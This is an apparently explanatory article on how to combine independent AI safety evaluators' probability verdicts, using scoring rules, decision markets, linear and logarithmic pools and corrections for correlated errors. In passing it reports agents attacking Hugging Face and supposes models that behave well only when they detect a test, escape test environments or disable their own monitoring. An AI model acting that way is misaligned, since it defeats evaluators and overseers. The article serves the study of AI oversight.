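# Combining independent safety verdicts: wagers, prediction markets and incentive-compatible scoring compared with simple averaging

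## Independent safety verdicts and the terms used to combine them

Regulators, company boards and emergency planners often have to decide whether something is safe when the specialists they consult disagree. Combining independent safety verdicts means turning those specialists' separate judgements into one probability. An *evaluator* is a person, organisation or AI model that judges safety without drawing on the other evaluators' judgements. A *verdict* is the judgement an evaluator reports, normally as a probability. The *organiser* is whoever collects the verdicts and decides.

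The organiser usually sees only the evaluators' reports, not the reasoning behind them. With the reasoning, the organiser could more easily discard a verdict based on a botched experiment or notice that two evaluators relied on the same data. But the reasoning may be private, a trade secret, or so laborious to check that checking it amounts to repeating the evaluation. The organiser then has only a few numbers, perhaps a record of each evaluator's past performance, and eventually the outcome, if it becomes known.

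The obvious way to combine several evaluators' probabilities is to average them. Some economists and computer scientists think an organiser can do better by making evaluators bet on their probabilities or trade against one another in a market, since people who know more should be willing to risk more. The organiser needs to know whether these methods beat a simple average, and how to learn whom to trust from reports and outcomes alone. Once money or influence depends on a number, some evaluators will have a reason to report one they don't believe, so the organiser also needs to know how misreporting affects the combined probability.

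*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on the best way to combine expert predictions, and no accepted theory of how experts' opinions should be combined. Researchers instead compare methods by their accuracy. The equally weighted average is hard to improve on, and the older studies cited in the review found only marginal gains from more advanced methods. Researchers also use different terms for this average, including "equal-weighting", "unweighted" and "50-50 weighting", which is a good reason to define terms early.

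### Who gives safety verdicts

Expert panels took up this work where accidents are too rare to estimate their probability from past records. Nuclear regulators have asked specialists for the probabilities of failures that few or no reactors have had, and volcanologists have estimated the probability of eruptions while officials decided whether to evacuate nearby residents.

Most evaluators of AI systems are outside organisations, and their position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the rival developer Anthropic, gave that attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He committed Anthropic to giving "employee-like access" to a team of evaluators embedded in the company, who would verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report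 incidents and help assess its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Later in September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive reports from both its internal team and the outsiders. That committee is about as close as the AI industry comes to the organiser described above. The reports it receives may not be comparable, though, because the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

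By mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. It also listed SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

OpenAI's terms were narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In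 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met the September promise.

The four assessors also look at different things. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models subvert their developers' control. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, as its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), while Goodfire's analysis of training runs is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Averaging answers to different questions makes no sense, so an organiser who wants one probability has to ask every evaluator the same question.

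From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, under Senate Bill 315, enacted in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* calls Illinois the first state with such a requirement. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. The audits test whether a developer complied with its own safety framework, so a clean audit does not give a probability of harm. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). That may well be true, but an organiser can still score a subjective judgement if the evaluator states it as a probability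 of something observable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators.

### Why the reasoning stays hidden

An independent verdict can reach readers without most of the evidence behind it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Even with full access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible readings.

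In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider can't determine which of them is right about the threshold simply by rereading the evidence.

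Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The pressure to redact is still easy to understand because, as a source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* observed, what a company counts as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

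The amount of work required would be an obstacle even if every company published everything. Apollo Research is sending six people into OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work that a board committee is not going to repeat.

### Five evaluators and one question

Suppose a developer wants to release a model. The organiser defines what counts as a serious incident, then asks five evaluators for the probability that the model will cause one within twelve months of release. Evaluator A reports 0.05, B and C each report 0.10, D reports 0.20 and E reports 0.60.

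*Resolution* is the later observation of whether the incident happened. After twelve months, somebody records a 1 if it did and a 0 if it didn't.

A *weight* is the share of influence that an evaluator has on the combined probability. If all five have a weight of one fifth, the result is the simple average, 0.21. If the organiser ignores E and averages the rest, it is about 0.11. With a weight of 0.40 for E and 0.15 for each of the others, it is about 0.31. An organiser who blocks any release above 0.15 would therefore allow or stop this one depending almost entirely on what they thought of E. E may have misread a log file or found something that the others missed, and the organiser doesn't have the reasoning that would show which.

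A *wager*, or stake, is the amount an evaluator puts at risk on a reported probability. If E wagered $1,000 on a report of 0.60 and A wagered $50 on a report of 0.05, the organiser might infer that E had better evidence, but E might equally be richer or more reckless. The evaluator chooses the wager, while the organiser's method sets the weight, which in some schemes depends on the wager.

### Scores that reward honest reports

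To learn from resolution, the organiser needs to score each probability against a 0 or a 1. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the two, so lower is better. D's 0.20 scores 0.64 if the incident happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. An organiser who pays for good scores can use one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, the five verdicts would score as follows.

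| Evaluator | Verdict | Brier gap, incident | Brier gap, no incident | Log score, incident | Log score, no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

Both are *proper scoring rules*: evaluators get their best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let an evaluator believe that the probability is p and report r. The incident happens with probability p and costs the evaluator (1 − r)²; otherwise the cost is r². The expected loss is

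p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), does not contain r, so the evaluator's report cannot change it. The other term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. If D believes the probability is 0.20, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.16. Lowering the report to 0.05 raises the expected loss to 0.1825, an increase of (0.05 − 0.20)², or 0.0225.

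Not every sensible-looking rule achieves this. Suppose the organiser used the plain gap between report and outcome, without squaring it. The expected loss would then be p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which is a straight line in r, so the best report always lies at one end of the scale. A, B, C and D would all do best to report 0, and E to report 1. The organiser could no longer see the difference between A's 0.05 and D's 0.20, which is large for a safety decision.

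The log score passes the same test, because its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is highest when r = p. It differs from the Brier score mostly in how it treats small probabilities. If A had reported 0.01 instead of 0.05 and the incident had happened, A's Brier gap would have grown only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the log score would have fallen from −3.00 to −4.61. A report of exactly 0 would have scored minus infinity. Since many serious safety questions concern rare events, the choice between the two rules matters more here than it would for football results.

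A single resolved question is weak evidence about an evaluator under either rule. If the true chance of an incident were 0.60, E would be exactly right, but A would still outscore E in the four cases out of ten where no incident followed. Only a series of resolved questions can show which evaluator is more accurate.

A scheme is *incentive-compatible* if, under stated assumptions, honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. Paying evaluators in proportion to a proper score is incentive-compatible if they care only about their expected payment, cannot affect the outcome, and gain nothing from the organiser's decision. If the organiser pays $1,000 times one minus the Brier gap, D loses an expected $22.50 by shading its report from 0.20 to 0.05, and a modest outside interest in the decision would offset that loss. An evaluator paid by the developer may well have such an interest. Anthropic,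 for example, will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Scored payments fit awkwardly with what evaluators themselves have asked for. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, says that embedded evaluators should accept no payment contingent on their findings. The signatories were presumably thinking of a developer that pays for favorable findings. But read literally, the condition also rules out payment by Brier score, because the score depends on the reported probability as well as on the outcome.

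### Two kinds of independence

People who call a panel independent usually mean that its members did not confer. An organiser can arrange this independence of process by collecting each verdict before anyone sees the others. Independence of error is a separate property. It means that learning evaluator A's verdict was too low would give no hint about whether evaluator B's was too low as well. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the major open challenges in combining predictions.

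Evaluators can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. If five organisations each did that in isolation, any false statement in the report that they all missed would affect all five verdicts. Interviewing the same pre-approved employees could also introduce shared errors. The model can be another common source of error, because one that behaves well whenever it detects a test could mislead every evaluator who relies on tests. Apollo Research cites its earlier work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

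In the example, A, B, C and D all gave estimates of 0.20 or below. If their errors are independent, E is probably wrong, because four separate investigations would all have had to miss the same danger. If all four relied on one set of test results from the developer, their agreement is closer to a single piece of evidence, and E's 0.60 deserves much more than a fifth of the weight. Because the five numbers are identical in both cases, the organiser can distinguish them only by knowing what each evaluator looked at, or by having enough resolved questions to see whether the same evaluators tend to be wrong on the same questions.

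## Writing safety questions that can be scored

Suppose evaluator D's report says "the model poses a low risk of serious harm if deployed with appropriate safeguards". The organiser can't score that sentence, because no later event would show it to be wrong. If an incident follows, D can reply that a low risk isn't zero, or that the safeguards weren't appropriate. METR and Anthropic both considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models low, but nobody can tell from that word alone whether they meant one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

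A version that the organiser can score is longer and duller:

> If the developer makes Model M available to paying customers before 1 March 2027, will M cause a serious incident within 365 days of release? A serious incident is a death, or a loss of at least $10 million to anyone other than the developer, that would not have happened without M's output or actions. The answer is 1 if a matching entry appears in the chosen public incident register within 90 days after that period ends, and otherwise 0. The organiser names three arbitrators before collecting verdicts, and they settle disputes by majority vote. If the developer has not released M before 1 March 2027, the organiser cancels the question.

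D can now answer 0.20, and the organiser can score that answer fifteen months after release. The extra 90 days allow for incidents that are discovered late. The arbitrators should be neither evaluators nor employees of the developer, since both could gain from the ruling. Even if the question is carefully worded, the arbitrators will probably have disputes to settle. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the same models had crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

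The source of the answer matters because evaluators who want a good score will forecast what the register will contain. If the register catches only half of all serious incidents, an evaluator who believes the risk is 0.20 does best to report 0.10. An organiser who overlooks this will think each evaluator's estimate of the risk is half what it actually is.

Precise wording also excludes some harms. A loss of $9 million doesn't count as an incident, and neither does the theft of the model itself if nobody can estimate the loss in dollars. The organiser can cover more kinds of harm by asking several questions about each model. But one unsafe model may then produce several bad outcomes, and these are weaker evidence about the evaluators than the same number of outcomes from separate models.

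### Rare incidents

Suppose the true probability of an incident is 1% for every model. A hundred questions would produce about one incident on average, with a 37% chance of none. One evaluator correctly reports 0.01 each time, while another reports 0.02. The higher report worsens the expected Brier score by (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001. If evaluators are paid $1,000 times one minus their Brier score, doubling the risk estimate costs the second evaluator ten cents a question on average.

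Luck easily outweighs a penalty that small. The reports of 0.01 score better overall only if fewer than 1.5% of the questions end in an incident. In a set of a hundred questions, two or more incidents would put the wrong evaluator ahead, which will happen about 26% of the time. The organiser would need about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of telling the two evaluators apart with a conventional significance test at the 5% level.

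The Brier score also penalises evaluators surprisingly little for understating a small risk. An evaluator who reports 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 loses only 0.000081 in expectation, which is less than the penalty for reporting 0.02. Under the log score, the expected penalty is 0.014 for the tenfold understatement and 0.003 for the doubling. That ordering makes more sense for safety and is a good reason to prefer the log score for rare events. Even so, separating reports of 0.01 and 0.02 by log score would take nearly 4,000 questions, because log scores vary more than Brier scores.

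Organisers can catch gross exaggeration much sooner. Someone who reports 0.20 for risks of 1% loses 0.036 a question, which is usually enough to detect after a dozen or so questions.

### Waiting for the outcome

The question above takes fifteen months to produce one data point. Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI lasts four months, so an organiser who asked that question would still be waiting for the answer long after the evaluators had left. By then the evaluators may have changed their staff and methods, or, if the evaluator is an AI model, its developer may have replaced it, so the answer would only show how good the old evaluator was.

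A shorter window gives the organiser each result sooner, but it also makes the event less likely, so each result carries less information about who was right. If incidents arrive at a steady rate, a probability of 0.10 over twelve months corresponds to about 0.026 over three.

### When a warning prevents its own test

The organiser blocks any release that scores above 0.15, and the simple average of the five verdicts is 0.21. The model therefore stays in the laboratory, and nobody finds out whether E's 0.60 was justified or too high. Over many models, the organiser's record covers only those the panel thought fairly safe. An evaluator who is good at recognising dangerous models will get little credit for it, because when the organiser acts on a correct warning, the model isn't released and the evidence that would confirm the warning never appears.

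Payment makes this worse. Suppose the organiser pays each evaluator $1,000 times one minus the Brier gap if the release goes ahead, and nothing if the organiser blocks it. If E honestly reports 0.60, the organiser blocks the release and E earns nothing. If E reports 0.30 instead, the average falls to exactly 0.15, the developer releases the model, and E can expect to earn $670. E therefore makes money by helping to release a model that E believes is more likely than not to cause a serious incident. E would have to guess the other verdicts to find the right number to report, but a market would show them.

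A flat fee for blocked models doesn't solve the problem. On a released model, an honest evaluator who believes the probability is p expects $1,000 × (1 − p(1 − p)), which is about $950 for A and $840 for D. With a fee of $900, E would no longer gain by understating the danger, but D would earn more from a block than from a release and so have a reason to exaggerate it.

The research on this problem mostly concerns *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast what would happen under each action a decision maker might take. They take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns their forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score. The decision maker then picks an action and cancels the bets on the other actions.

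*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can exploit the cancelled bets. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert gains nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to gain 2/9 of a point on the quadratic score (a close relative of the Brier score), and the company makes the investment that the expert thinks is worse.

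The expert faces no penalty for lying about wind, because the company never builds the wind farm and never scores the forecast. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such manipulation as costless after the event, since cancelled markets have no financial effect on participating experts.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker always takes the action that looks best, then under any scoring rule some expert in the market will sometimes do as well or better by misreporting. In 2011, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result to any decision rule that ever gives an available action zero probability, such as "block everything above 0.15".

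Their proof starts with two experts who agree about everything except an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. No outcome can distinguish their beliefs, so any given report has the same expected payment for both. A payment rule therefore can't make a different report strictly best for each expert, as rewarding both for honesty would require.

### Deciding partly by lottery

Chen and colleagues also found a way to keep experts from gaining by steering the decision. The decision maker gives every action some positive probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and divides each expert's score by the probability of the action drawn. If that probability is 2%, the score is multiplied by 50. This division offsets each action's chance of being drawn, so on average experts earn the same as if the decision maker could try every action and score every forecast.

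Suppose the organiser in the example releases the model with probability 0.98 if the average is at or below 0.15, and with probability 0.02 if it is above. If E honestly reports 0.60, E has a 2% chance of being paid. The organiser multiplies that payment, which would otherwise average $760, by fifty, so the expected payment is $760. If E reports 0.30 instead, release is almost certain but the expected payment is $670, so E now earns $90 more on average by reporting honestly.

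The guarantee rests on assumptions that a safety panel may not meet. Experts must care only about their expected payment, and a 2% chance of a fiftyfold payment will not appeal to everyone. They must also have no stake in the decision, a complication that Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside. The guarantee also covers each forecast only in isolation, so an expert who can trade more than once may still profit by misleading the others early and correcting them later.

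The lottery is the larger difficulty, because the possible bill grows without limit as the probability of release approaches zero. With a 2% chance of release, the organiser might owe each of the five evaluators $50,000, or $250,000 in total. The smallest workable probability is the largest total payment before scaling divided by the budget. For five evaluators who can earn $1,000 each and a budget of $100,000, that is 5%, so the organiser would have to release one in twenty of the models that the panel considered too dangerous. If a serious incident costs $1 billion and its probability is 0.21, each of these lotteries has an expected cost of $10.5 million, which no sensible regulator would accept to keep five evaluators honest over $5,000 in payments before scaling.

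A promise to hold the lottery is also hard to believe. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who must sometimes risk hiring the slower of two developers to keep the forecasts honest, which they call "simply not credible behavior". According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact decision rule, as long as they trust that every action has a positive probability. But evaluators wouldn't trust an organiser who announced a small chance of releasing a model that might kill someone. They would expect the organiser to cancel the release if the lottery selected it, and they would report accordingly.

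Some researchers have looked for ways to avoid the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers a lender who asks people which borrowers will repay, and lends to those who seem least likely to default. Participants' uncertainty when they report is supposed to make honesty strictly best without any random loans. That may work when many borrowers compete for loans and nobody can be sure who will get one. It looks less promising for a single model that everyone on the panel considers dangerous, because they can then be almost sure of the decision.

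Chen and colleagues' 2014 article also covers asking a single expert to recommend an action. The payments are set so that the expert earns the most by recommending the action the organiser prefers. This requires no lottery and works for an organiser who wants the best expected result. But the organiser gets one recommendation instead of five probabilities, and must first decide which expert to ask.

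### Outcomes that don't require a release

If releasing a dangerous model to see what happens is unacceptable, the organiser can ask a question whose answer will become known whether or not the model is released.

Planned tests are the most practical choice. The organiser might ask, "In the March exercise, will the outside team get Model M to leave its test environment in at least 5 of 200 attempts?" The answer is known within weeks. The organiser can also set the threshold so that the event is roughly as likely as not, which avoids hundreds of questions with only a handful of incidents. The only firm requirement is that the organiser commits to running the test whatever the verdicts are, because cancelling it after the panel warns of danger brings back the incentive to lie.

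Running a test doesn't show how much its result matters. D's 0.20 might come from a 25% chance that the model fails the test, a 50% chance of an incident after release if it fails, and a 10% chance if it passes. The organiser can use the test to score only the 25%. D could be much better at predicting test results than at estimating the other two numbers, and the gap between those skills would be wider for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

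Near-term proxies are events that tend to come before serious harm, such as a confirmed case of the model bypassing an access control during a sixty-day trial with a few hundred customers. They occur in real use, which makes them closer to what the organiser cares about, and they should be more frequent than disasters. However, somebody has to permit the trial, and a panel that can stop it can prevent the outcome from being observed. If the developer does the monitoring, it can lower the count by checking less carefully, and evaluators who suspect this will forecast the developer's diligence as well as the model's behaviour.

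A later, more expensive audit can provide an answer even for a model that is never released. Months after the verdicts, a larger team with full access investigates a specific question, such as whether the model can disable its own monitoring, and the organiser scores the earlier verdicts against the finding. Since nobody can afford to audit every model this way, the organiser can pick models by lottery. If each model has a one-in-ten chance of an audit, the organiser multiplies the scores by ten when one takes place. If alarming verdicts make an audit more likely, dividing the scores by the actual probability keeps evaluators from adjusting their verdicts to cause or avoid one. This is the method of Chen and colleagues without the danger, because an unlucky draw leads at worst to an expensive investigation.

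Auditors can be wrong. If they share a blind spot with most of the panel, the one evaluator who notices the problem will lose money. An organiser who can't afford even occasional audits will have to consider schemes that don't require a known outcome.

### How many resolved questions are enough

An organiser who suspects that another method beats the simple average can score both on the same questions. The organiser subtracts the other method's Brier gap from the simple average's on each question, then tests whether the mean of these differences is reliably above zero.

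These differences vary a lot. Giving E a weight of 0.40 raises the combined probability from 0.21 to about 0.31. That improves the Brier gap by 0.14 if an incident happens and worsens it by 0.05 if none does, so a standard deviation of 0.10 is a reasonable assumption. Suppose the other method's true advantage is 0.01 on average. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the organiser needs

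n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 / 0.01)² = 784

resolved questions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only a hundred questions, the chance of detecting the same advantage is about 17%. The number needed depends heavily on how large the advantage is.

| True mean advantage in Brier score | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 31 |
| 0.02 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 784 |
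| 0.005 | 3,136 |

Resolving 784 questions would take almost twenty years at forty a year. If the organiser blocks a third of the models, the panel has to answer 1,176 questions to get 784 outcomes. If each answer required an audit as large as Apollo Research's pilot, the total would be 1,568 person-years. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about successive versions of one model are not.

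Measuring *calibration*, the match between experts' stated confidence and how often they are right, also takes many judgements. Bolger and Rowe estimated in 2015 that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). Bolger and Rowe also thought ten test questions were too few to determine whether an expert is calibrated. Their figure isn't directly comparable with 784, because an evaluator can be well calibrated and still uninformative, but both are far more than most panels will ever have.

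Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) report in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that panels typically answer fewer than twenty such questions. They examined a common check in which experts give ranges that they are, say, 80% sure contain the true value, and pass if exactly 80% of the ranges do. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 30% chance of getting exactly eight out of ten, but only a 14% chance of getting exactly forty out of fifty, so asking more questions makes a good expert more likely to fail. With thirteen questions, as in one of their data sets, passing is impossible because it would take 10.4 correct ranges. They propose a test that allows a margin of error and presumes that experts are badly calibrated until the data show otherwise. That presumption suits safety work, but they warn that even this test may need more questions than is practical.

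Defenders of short tests usually say that ten questions will at least expose the worst experts. The table above supports a similar claim for about thirty resolved questions, after which an organiser can reasonably drop an evaluator whose Brier scores are worse than the others' by 0.05 or more. But thirty questions are too few to justify giving D 22% of the weight and B only 18%.

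## Averaging verdicts without stakes

With so few resolved questions, it is natural to treat all five evaluators alike and combine their verdicts by a fixed rule. Such a rule needs no track record and takes no extra work, so a scheme with weights, wagers or a market is worth using only if it performs better.

The simple average of the five verdicts is 0.21. The *median*, which is the middle verdict when the organiser lines them up from lowest to highest, is 0.10. The *logarithmic pool* works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A's 0.05 corresponds to odds of 0.0526 and E's 0.60 to odds of 1.5. With equal weights, the organiser multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

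(0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.1111 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.189

0.189 / (1 + 0.189) ≈ 0.16

This geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. The organiser blocks releases above 0.15, so it would block this one under the simple average or the logarithmic pool, but not under the median. The rules also respond very differently when one evaluator changes a report.

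| Rule | All five verdicts | Without E | E reports 0.99 | A reports 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

E's verdict accounts for more than half of the simple average. The median, however, is the same for any verdict from E of at least 0.10. It works like a majority vote, since it exceeds 0.15 only if at least three of the five verdicts do. That protects the organiser from one crank or one person bribed to exaggerate. But if D and E both found a fatal flaw and reported 0.99, the median would still be 0.10.

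The logarithmic pool is most sensitive to changes in reports close to 0 or 1. If A lowered its verdict from 0.05 to 0.035, the pool would fall below 0.15 and the developer could release the model. A report of exactly 0 brings the pool to 0 whatever the others report, so an organiser who uses this rule should at least refuse reports of 0 and 1.

Neyman and Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, defend this sensitivity with an example. A well-informed weather model gives a 0.1% chance of a major hurricane, and another gives 20% because it has little evidence either way. The simple average is about 10%, which might be high enough to justify evacuating a city, while the logarithmic pool is about 1.6%. They argue that a calibrated forecaster who reports a very low probability must have good evidence, and so may deserve more influence.

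The argument works for weather models because meteorologists can check the models' calibration against years of outcomes. A safety panel rarely has such a record, and in the example it's far from clear that E is the badly informed one.

### What an average guarantees

The simple average has one advantage that needs no assumptions about the evaluators. If an incident happens, their mean Brier gap is 0.6645, and the gap for the combined 0.21 is 0.6241. If none happens, the figures are 0.0845 and 0.0441. In both cases the average does better by 0.0404, because for any set of verdicts pᵢ with mean p̄, and an outcome y of 0 or 1,

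mean of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + mean of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term is the variance of the verdicts, which is never negative and doesn't depend on the outcome. The average verdict's score is therefore always at least as good as the expected score of an evaluator picked at random, and the advantage grows with the panel's disagreement.

Neyman and Roughgarden show that this is one case of a general rule. In their setup, a forecaster is paid by a proper scoring rule and pays each hired expert a share of what the expert's own report would earn under the same rule. For each scoring rule, one way of pooling the reports gives the forecaster the largest guaranteed profit, and that profit is the same whatever happens. This method is the linear pool for a quadratic score such as Brier and the logarithmic pool for the log score. In the example, the logarithmic pool scores 0.107 higher than the mean log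 score of the five.

Since the log score suits rare events better, this looks like a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool for safety questions. Neyman and Roughgarden also cite evidence that it often outperforms the linear pool, although practitioners use the linear pool far more. The guarantee is modest, though, because it compares the pool only with a randomly chosen evaluator. If no incident follows, for example, A does much better than the average, with a Brier gap of 0.0025 against 0.0441. The guarantee also leaves out the harm from clearing a dangerous model, so A's ability to pull the logarithmic pool below the threshold matters more than a small gain in expected score.

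### Pushing the average towards certainty

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious. McAndrew and colleagues describe a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated because it spreads the probability too widely. For a yes-or-no event, the average stays too close to one half. Statisticians therefore recommend transforming the pooled forecast. The simplest transformation is *extremising*, in which the organiser multiplies the logarithm of the pooled odds by a factor above one to push the probability away from one half.

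Extremising can be right when evaluators have different evidence. Suppose two evaluators both start with a 0.50 probability that a model is unsafe. Each runs a different test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the model is safe, so each reports 0.20, and the average is also 0.20. Somebody who had seen both results would multiply the two likelihood ratios, arrive at odds of sixteen to one in favour of safety, and report 0.06. If the two evaluators had run the same test, 0.20 would have been correct. The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much evidence the evaluators share, and an organiser who sees only their reported probabilities doesn't know that.

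Applying a factor of 1.5 to the five verdicts lowers the logarithmic pool from 0.16 to about 0.08 and the simple average from 0.21 to 0.12. In both cases, the organiser releases a model they would otherwise have blocked, despite having learned nothing new about it.

For rare events, one half is also the wrong reference point for extremising. Suppose two evaluators both start by believing that 5% of such models cause an incident. Each runs a separate test and gets a result four times as likely if the model is dangerous. Both report about 0.17, but someone who had both results would report 0.46. Extremising away from one half by a factor of 1.5 lowers the estimate to 0.09 when it should rise. An organiser can fix this by measuring distance from the 5% starting point instead. The same factor then raises the logarithmic pool of the five verdicts from 0.16 to 0.26. But the starting point for a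 new kind of AI system is one of the things people disagree about most, and here it decides whether the model is released.

Fitting the extremising factor to past results is also risky, because blocked models leave no outcomes. If none of the released models caused an incident, raising the factor keeps improving the past scores, so the best-fitting factor is infinite. An organiser should be very reluctant to extremise a low risk estimate on that kind of evidence.

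### How many evaluators the panel is worth

Averaging reduces error because one evaluator's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. How much it helps depends on whether they tend to err together. Let each of n evaluators make an error with variance σ², and let c be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their mean error contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

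[nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n.

For m fully independent evaluators, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of evaluators*:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)c].

With c = 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. They cut the typical error by only 23% compared with one evaluator, whereas five independent evaluators would cut it by 55%. Adding more evaluators with the same c doesn't help much. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and the equivalent number can never exceed 1/c, which is two.

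Weighting can recover some of the lost information if the correlations are uneven. Suppose again that A, B, C and D share one set of test results and make identical errors, while E works separately and is equally accurate. The simple average is then equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators. If the organiser counts the four as one evaluator and gives E half the weight, the panel is equivalent to two, and the combined probability rises from 0.21 to 0.36. To do this, the organiser has to know which evaluators shared which evidence.

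### Panels of language models

Few human panels answer enough questions for anyone to estimate c precisely. Language models can answer thousands. Developers now often use panels of them to grade other models' work, so researchers have started measuring how independent the models are. These panels usually decide yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions by majority vote. The justification is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, by which the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

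Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on three sets of 1,000 language questions. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it is to choose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

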